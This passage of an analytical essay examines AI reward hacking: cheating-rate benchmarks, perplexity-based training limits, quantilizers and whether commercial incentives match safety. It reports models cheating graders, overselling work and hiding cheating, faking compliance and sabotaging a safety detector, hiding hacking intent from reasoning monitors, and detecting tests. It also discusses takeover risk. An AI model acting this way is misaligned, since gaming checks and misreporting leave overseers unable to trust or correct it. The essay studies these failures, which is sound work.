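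### Whether customers punish reward hacking

In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a set of tests that measures how often agents cheat when a task gives them the chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

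Gray Swan says the target cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each model had 50 opportunities a day and cheated at its measured rate, Astra would cheat about twice in five days, Fable about twice a day, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 31 times a day.

The spread suggests that market discipline is weak or slow, because a company could hardly sell a model that cheats half the time if customers reliably abandoned models that cheat. But it could also reflect a trade-off, since Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and some buyers may accept more cheating for a lower price. Buyers also had little way to compare models until independent tests existed, so they couldn't have punished the worst ones. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that publishing the rates will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's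 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Only these two companies had publicly repaired their training environments after embarrassing incidents, so publicity and fear of regulation may have influenced them more than customers did. Both sell some of the most capable models, which suggests that they didn't reduce cheating mainly by training less. Better environments and graders are a more likely explanation, though nobody outside the companies has tested it.

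The ranking also depends on the test. Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. So Google can evidently reduce a risk when it tries, and it may have given reward hacking a lower priority. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and found reward hacking rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9%. Later Claude models cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a perfect score on one set of tests doesn't mean a company has solved the problem.

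### Fixing the environments or training less

After Anthropic published its findings, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation asked alignment researchers how far they supported the simple remedy of fixing the environments. Shavit said much of the remaining hope for solving alignment with ordinary engineering rested on this remedy.

Some critics replied that no company can fix every faulty training environment. Better review might reduce the faulty share from 10% to 1%, but a capable model trained on thousands of environments would still find some of the remaining faults. They also argued that a model can have serious problems unrelated to cheating. A model that never cheats in training may have learned to be honest, or it may only have learned that cheating wasn't rewarded there. Both kinds of model would behave the same way until they had an easy opportunity to cheat in a customer's system.

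One answer to the critics is that a developer doesn't need perfect environments if cheating loses reward on average. Suppose a model faces a task it can't do honestly. A successful cheat earns 1, a caught cheat loses 0.2, and an honest failure earns nothing. If cheating works in 10% of environments and the model can't tell which ones, an attempt earns 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 on average, and training discourages it. If the model learns to recognize a group of environments in which cheating works 60% of the time, an attempt there earns 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 on average, and training encourages it.

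Penalizing cheating can thus substitute for fixing the reward, but only while the developer catches most attempts and the model can't predict which ones will go undetected. Better models are better at investigating cheating but also at judging where they can get away with it, so it is hard to say whether the developer or the cheating model gains more as models improve. The developer also has to penalize failed attempts to cheat. Many graders give these the same zero as an honest failure, so the model risks no extra penalty by trying.

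Other commentators proposed a more direct remedy: less reinforcement learning. Developers often choose tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which it solves in perhaps one attempt out of 64. The commentators argued that such tasks leave the model no room for anything except getting a passing score. They suggested that the model's better habits might survive if developers used tasks it solves about one time in four and gave up the last few percent of performance.

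A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose one attempt in 64 succeeds by cheating. If honest attempts also succeed one time in 64, half of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If honest attempts succeed one time in four, only 6% are. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyzed, the share of errors among accepted answers grew only once it exceeded half. The share of cheats is therefore close to that threshold on very hard tasks and well below it on moderately hard ones.

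Training on easier tasks needn't waste computing, either. By the earlier calculation, 90% of groups of eight attempts are useful for training when the model succeeds one time in four, but only 12% are when it succeeds one time in 64. A company that uses very hard tasks therefore either wastes computing on many groups that teach the model nothing or has the model attempt each task many more times. But a rare success on a very hard task may teach the model something that a hundred successes on easier tasks would not.

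Nobody has measured this trade-off at the scale of a commercial model. One commentator illustrated it with invented numbers. If a very hard environment improved capability ten times as much as a moderately hard one but did a hundred times as much harm, ten moderate environments would give the same capability with a tenth of the harm. On those numbers, a company should do more reinforcement learning on easier tasks, and "training less" would refer to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the amount of computing.

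Customers like what hard training produces, which gives companies a commercial reason not to train less. In the same discussion, one user described asking a Claude model how a feature of a video game worked. The model found that nobody had documented it, downloaded 84 megabytes of the game's code and worked out the answer. This useful persistence is hard to separate from the kind that leads a model to attack its grader. Companies will therefore probably resist any remedy that reduces persistence in general, and prefer graders that distinguish acceptable methods from unacceptable ones.

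### A limit that could increase reinforcement learning

Companies might also agree on shared limits. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure for such limits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. On OpenAI's main test data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8.

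Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki conceded that perplexity does not capture progress outside pretraining. For example, reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity.

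Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this gap a central objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, developers could game it, and a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a company could game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.

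The table gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by IT之家, another Chinese outlet. The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI had used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason, so the figures show how much a company can improve a model without changing its loss.

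Kaplan's third objection is the most relevant to rewards. If companies can't compete by pretraining larger models, additional reinforcement learning becomes more valuable, so they have a commercial reason to do more of it before stopping, even if the rewards are no better. Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on one pretrained model, which shows that substituting it for larger pretraining is practical. Kaplan argues that this route carries more risk. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

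Some of Kaplan's other figures suggest that larger pretrained models behave better. Four Anthropic models, from smallest to largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which could lower the scores without improving behaviour. The models may also have differed in their later training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

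The objection applies to a limit based on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two scientists therefore disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about whether to have limits. They also discuss a case in which restraint in one stage of training would increase optimization in another, making errors in the reward more harmful.

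### A passing problem or a recurring cost

Reward failures might be early problems that fade as the technology matures. If so, each failure should take less effort to fix than the last, cheating should fall toward zero, and companies should eventually be able to stop paying for special precautions. Gray Swan's low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit this reading, as does how quickly both companies returned to training. With its plans for better graders, containment and monitoring, OpenAI likewise treats the problem as one that engineering can solve. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for this, arguing that it is wrong to regard the problem as mostly prosaic.

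The order of events fits a recurring cost better. Anthropic began building monitoring tools after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and improved them with each generation of models. A year later it still had to discard three days of training, and two months after that it found faults in over a tenth of its environments. The effort needed to deal with a failure grew from a few classifiers to a month-long overhaul because the tasks had become harder and more numerous. OpenAI's monitoring will also add to the cost of every run for as long as the company keeps it.

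OpenAI said it expects to pause again, but it said so during a pause caused by a gap in its network restrictions that perfect rewards would not have closed. The statement is therefore weaker evidence for a recurring cost of bad rewards than it first appears. Counting every halt in 2026 as a response to bad rewards would overstate that cost.

Where a reward was clearly at fault, both companies repaired it and went on training. The repairs took staff time, delayed tasks and lost the companies a few days of computing, but there is no public sign that either settled for a permanently lower level of optimization. Errors have kept returning, but so far each has been cheap enough to fix that the companies had little commercial reason to limit optimization for long. The April 2026 freeze came closest to an exception, because human reviewers couldn't keep up with the flagged environments. If companies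 go on adding environments faster than they can review them, similar freezes are likely, and they will cost more as each month of reinforcement learning becomes more valuable.

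## Whether restraint for profit matches restraint for safety

A company stops optimizing when further training would lose it money. It judges this from test results, refunds and cancelled subscriptions, which measure harm to the company and its customers. The researchers who proposed mild optimization wanted to protect against harm that nobody has measured, including harm to people who never bought the product. These aims can require different limits on training, and a better reward can make further training profitable without making it safe.

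### What a quantilizer guarantees

A quantilizer samples only from the top-scoring fraction q of its base distribution and scales up the probabilities of those actions, so it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times as high. MIRI explains that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

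Suppose one in 1,000 replies from a company's human support staff tells a customer to put a damaged battery in the household rubbish, and each of these replies causes an average of $500 in fire damage to other people. That averages 50 cents of harm per reply. If the reward model gives these replies top scores because they are short and confident, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sends them one time in 100, raising the harm to $5 per reply. With q = 0.001, it sends only these replies, and the harm is $500 per reply. So if a better reward model makes it profitable to lower q from 0.1 to 0.001, the bound on expected harm rises from 10 to 1,000 times the harm that staff cause.

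The bound describes the worst case. A reward model that gave the battery replies low scores would eliminate them at either value of q. But a developer can rely on the bound without knowing which replies are harmful, as long as the base distribution is safe enough.

The KL limits that companies use give no such guarantee. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from its base distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a particular reply from one in a million to about 20%, a 200,000-fold increase. Training would produce that policy only if the reward strongly favoured the reply.

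Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best available guarantee. Carey divides an action's true value into the score the system receives and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part can make an action far worse than its score but only slightly better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If hidden losses are limited, either maximizing the score or copying the demonstrations gives a better guarantee. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying gives any guarantee.

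If the worst a chatbot's failure can lead to is a refund, its hidden losses are limited and its developer has little need for a quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* argues that even a quantilizer would not be safe enough for a fully autonomous, general-purpose AI, because the AI's actions could have enormous good or bad effects long afterwards. Safety researchers worry most about systems of this kind.

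Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score differed from the real aim. In one, a robot had to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. In all three games, quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than the maximizing agents did. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, where a company would have little reason to pay for them instead of imitating its staff.

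Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, an agent that chooses each of three successive actions with q = 0.1 could carry out a particular sequence 1,000 times as often as the base distribution would. If the harm comes from the combination of actions, longer tasks loosen the bound even if q stays the same.

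### Adding harm to outsiders

In the earlier profit model, with p = 1, α = 1 and c = 0.05, cutting the reward error β from 0.1 to 0.01 moved the most profitable stopping point from 3.3 to 8.3. If optimization also harms people who aren't customers, and so can't respond by buying less, the effect of a better reward depends on where the harm comes from.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable d | 3.3 | 8.3 |
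| Harm if it equals 0.02d² | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| Harm if it equals 0.2βd² | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The second row covers harm unrelated to reward errors. For example, a more persistent coding agent might do exactly what its user wants while overloading other people's websites. A better reward doesn't make this less likely at a given d, and the harm grows sixfold because the company trains harder. In the third row, the harm comes from the same errors that spoil the product, such as a habit of cheating. The company still trains harder, but the harm falls by more than a third.

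Nobody has measured either kind of harm, so these simplified numbers only illustrate how the two cases differ. A better reward can increase harm and still be beneficial overall. In the second row, profit minus harm rises from 1.44 to 2.78. If the harm were five times as large, profit minus harm would instead fall from 0.56 to −2.78, a net loss.

Even if all harm comes from reward errors, better rewards reduce it only if they outpace cheaper computing. In the third row, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the harm slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25, because the extra training outweighs the reduction in error. The harm falls only when β is cut further. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper while β stays at 0.01, the company trains to d = 33 and the harm rises to 2.2, ten times its level at β = 0.1 and the original computing price.

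### The case for optimizing more as rewards improve

Some researchers who favour mild optimization think its limits should loosen as rewards get better. They would calculate q from how accurate the reward is on ordinary behaviour instead of picking it by hand. A developer with a poor reward would then hold back much more than one with a good reward.

Carey's framework shows how this might work. When the hidden part of an action's value is never positive, a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is the average score of the actions it picks minus k/q, where k is the average hidden loss in the base distribution. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If k is 0.1, the best guarantee comes from a q of about 0.18. If a better reward brings nine tenths of the hidden loss into the score, k falls to 0.01 and the best q falls to about 0.03.

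The developer is now selecting about seven times as strictly, yet the largest possible hidden loss has fallen from about 0.55 to 0.38, and guaranteed performance has risen from 0.9 to 1.9. This is the best argument that better rewards reduce the need for restraint, because it holds even for a developer who cares only about the worst case. It also requires the reward to be accurate only on average across the base distribution, so the reward can still be wrong about strange behaviour.

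But this developer chooses q to get the best guarantee, whereas a company chooses it to get the most profit. If a company lowers q from 0.1 to 0.001, k has to fall at least a hundredfold to keep the worst case from getting worse. The company would learn from sales figures whether customers liked the new model, but not how k had changed, which includes losses that fall on other people.

A critic of the proposal pointed out that a developer will always be tempted to optimize a little harder. One reply is that a calculated q is less tempting to change than an arbitrary one. This seems optimistic, because the calculation depends on an estimate of the reward's error, and a developer that wants to optimize harder can find reasons to lower that estimate.

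Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes another optimist, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares making AI safe to making aircraft safe. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections and engineers move on to the next problem. Engineers also test aircraft and build in redundancy before anything goes wrong. Decker expects the same approach to work for AI, and regards alignment research as part of making AI more capable. If he's right, the repairs companies make for profit are also the ones needed for safety.

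Astral Codex Ten replies by imagining Decker as the slave of demons who think far more slowly than he does. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, so he learns to avoid both. They can't supervise him well, so he flatters them and hands in work that is just good enough. The demons see a worker whose record keeps improving, and they plan to make a million copies of him. The story assumes that an AI would have aims of its own to hide, which is part of the dispute. But it does identify a weakness in the comparison with aircraft, because an AI could behave better when it is being inspected, which a cracked engine part can't do.

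### Visible and hidden failures

Companies have good commercial reasons to fix reward hacking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, observes that reward hacking makes models less usable and holds back further reinforcement learning, so companies might solve it without outside help. But the post warns that some researchers will train away the hacks they can see without checking whether the harder ones are gone too.

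The post describes an OpenAI experiment in which this went wrong. OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to hack. The model stopped writing about hacking but kept hacking almost as often. A company that judged the repair by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it had worked.

Some hacks also reach the public before anyone notices them. The Japanese company Sakana AI built an agent to make programs for AI chips run faster. Sakana tested each new program by running the original first and then checking that the new one gave the same answer. One of the agent's programs did no calculation and instead reused the piece of memory where the original had left the correct answer. Sakana missed this and released the agent and its programs. The example supports both sides, since the developer didn't catch the hack but outside researchers found it soon after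 the release.

A commenter on the post expected AI developers to respond to reward hacking mainly by paying for better data and closer supervision. That works while people can spot most hacks with enough effort, as the commenter thought they could in 2025, but it would stop working if models became much better than people at the task. The commenter therefore wanted outside researchers to work on methods that don't need anyone to detect the hack, such as asking the model whether it cheated and lowering its reward if it answers yes.

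Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes in detail the failures that might remain. The author found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work and skipped the harder parts of large tasks without saying so. In one case, the author had several agents try to improve a score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had earned its high score by blatant cheating. The model didn't clearly flag the cheating, but acknowledged it immediately when asked.

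The author expects companies to fix the problems they can easily notice and measure, and gives a 70% chance that this behaviour will become much less of an obstacle on similar tasks within a year. The author thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be almost as hard as producing it. Safety research includes a lot of this work. A company could get its models to perform well on the tasks it sells by collecting labels for those tasks, but this might help little on tasks that nobody can label reliably.

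The post also suggests that commercial selection could make hidden failures worse. Companies prefer training methods whose models behave well for customers. This preference favours models that have stopped cheating, but also models that cheat only in training or conceal long-term aims.

This account rests mostly on one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Gray Swan later tested the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models and found low cheating rates, which fits the author's forecast for failures that are easy to notice. But Gray Swan can count only the cheating it detects, so its results are weak evidence about cheating it misses.

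Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made a stronger version of the argument in lectures in November 2026. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano, speaking only for himself, thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he also warned that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want.

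Even so, Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders, which companies have a reason to do, will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In the profit model, harm might come mostly from ordinary reward errors for a few years and then mostly from something else. A company could see better rewards make its models safer each year and wrongly conclude that this would continue.

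### Whether the harm comes from the same errors

Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable training environments provides some evidence that restraint for profit matches restraint for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that the resulting model was no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused requests to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. It did these things only when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. The bad behaviour stayed close to the kind of task that had taught it through faulty rewards, so fixing those rewards would probably remove much of the harm.

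The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment with a less comforting result. Researchers gave a model hints about cheating and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to fake compliance with safety rules. When researchers asked for help with the code for their safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat, and a company that checked only its chat product would have stopped training at that point, but the model still misbehaved when programming.

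Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. Anthropic thinks this is because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to connect cheating with deception and sabotage.

These results suggest that harm from reward errors doesn't stay in fixed proportion to the errors, contrary to the assumption in the profit model. Giving an AI permission to cheat can reduce the harm without fixing the reward, and training on human feedback can fix part of the product while leaving harm elsewhere. Both experiments support the idea that reward errors cause some of the harm that concerns safety researchers. They can't show how much harm would remain with perfect rewards, because Anthropic was studying faulty ones.

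### Making companies bear the missing cost

If harm equals 0.02d² and a company had to pay for all of it, the company would stop at d = 2.9 instead of 3.3 with the worse reward, and at 6.3 instead of 8.3 with the better one. The gap between the most profitable stopping point and the best one overall grows fivefold as the reward improves. Making companies pay for harm to outsiders therefore becomes more important with better rewards, unless the harm comes from the errors that those rewards remove. A company that paid in full would still train harder with the better reward, and harm would rise from 0.17 to 0.78, well below the 1.39 it would reach if the company did not have to pay.

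Legal liability could impose some of this cost. It would work only if someone noticed the harm and traced it to the model, so it would miss many of the failures that customers miss. If victims recovered half their losses, the company with the better reward would stop at 7.1 and cause harm of 1.02. Liability is weakest against the disaster that Christiano fears, which he thinks has a probability nearer to 10% than 1% over the next year. A company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could make it pay anything after an AI takeover.

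Business customers might demand independent tests before they buy. Gray Swan's Zico Kolter argues, as reported by iAfrica, that a business running an open model on its own computers wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in. Such a customer could be blamed for what its agents do, so it has reason to care about some harm to other people. Gray Swan also argues, according to TechRadar, that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of bigger problems when the stakes are higher. If so, buyers who avoid cheating models for their own convenience would also protect outsiders.

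But published tests can also become targets. According to Redwood Research, AI companies are steadily improving their scores on the limited measures of alignment they have, but it's unclear how far the improvement carries over to other work. A cheating rate that helps sell a model is another proxy reward that a company can overoptimize. Buyers could partly prevent this by keeping some tests secret and changing them often, though that wouldn't help much if models can tell a test from real work.

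Limits that bind every developer wouldn't depend on customers noticing anything, and they remove the fear that a more reckless rival will take the market. Christiano's third lecture covers transparency, common safety standards and international coordination, and he thinks companies should probably slow down now. Shared limits also have to cover the kind of optimization that causes the harm, and the proposed limit based on perplexity was weak mainly because it didn't.

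Christiano also told Patel that risk assessment and governance probably aren't mature enough for people to notice when AI development starts to go wrong, so a limit that takes effect only after a warning might come too late. He thinks that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed its release for safety, someone could well steal the model or the methods behind it. The company would then have given up the revenue without preventing the harm, so he wants developers to improve their security before they have to rely on restraint.

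Redwood Research suggests a smaller change: encouraging companies to shift some effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy. Companies would gain commercially from this, so they might need little persuading. But it would also make AI companies more successful and could speed up AI progress, which the author thinks is generally bad. The author therefore advises safety researchers to leave ordinary software tasks to the companies and focus on work that is very hard to check, where customers exert the least pressure.
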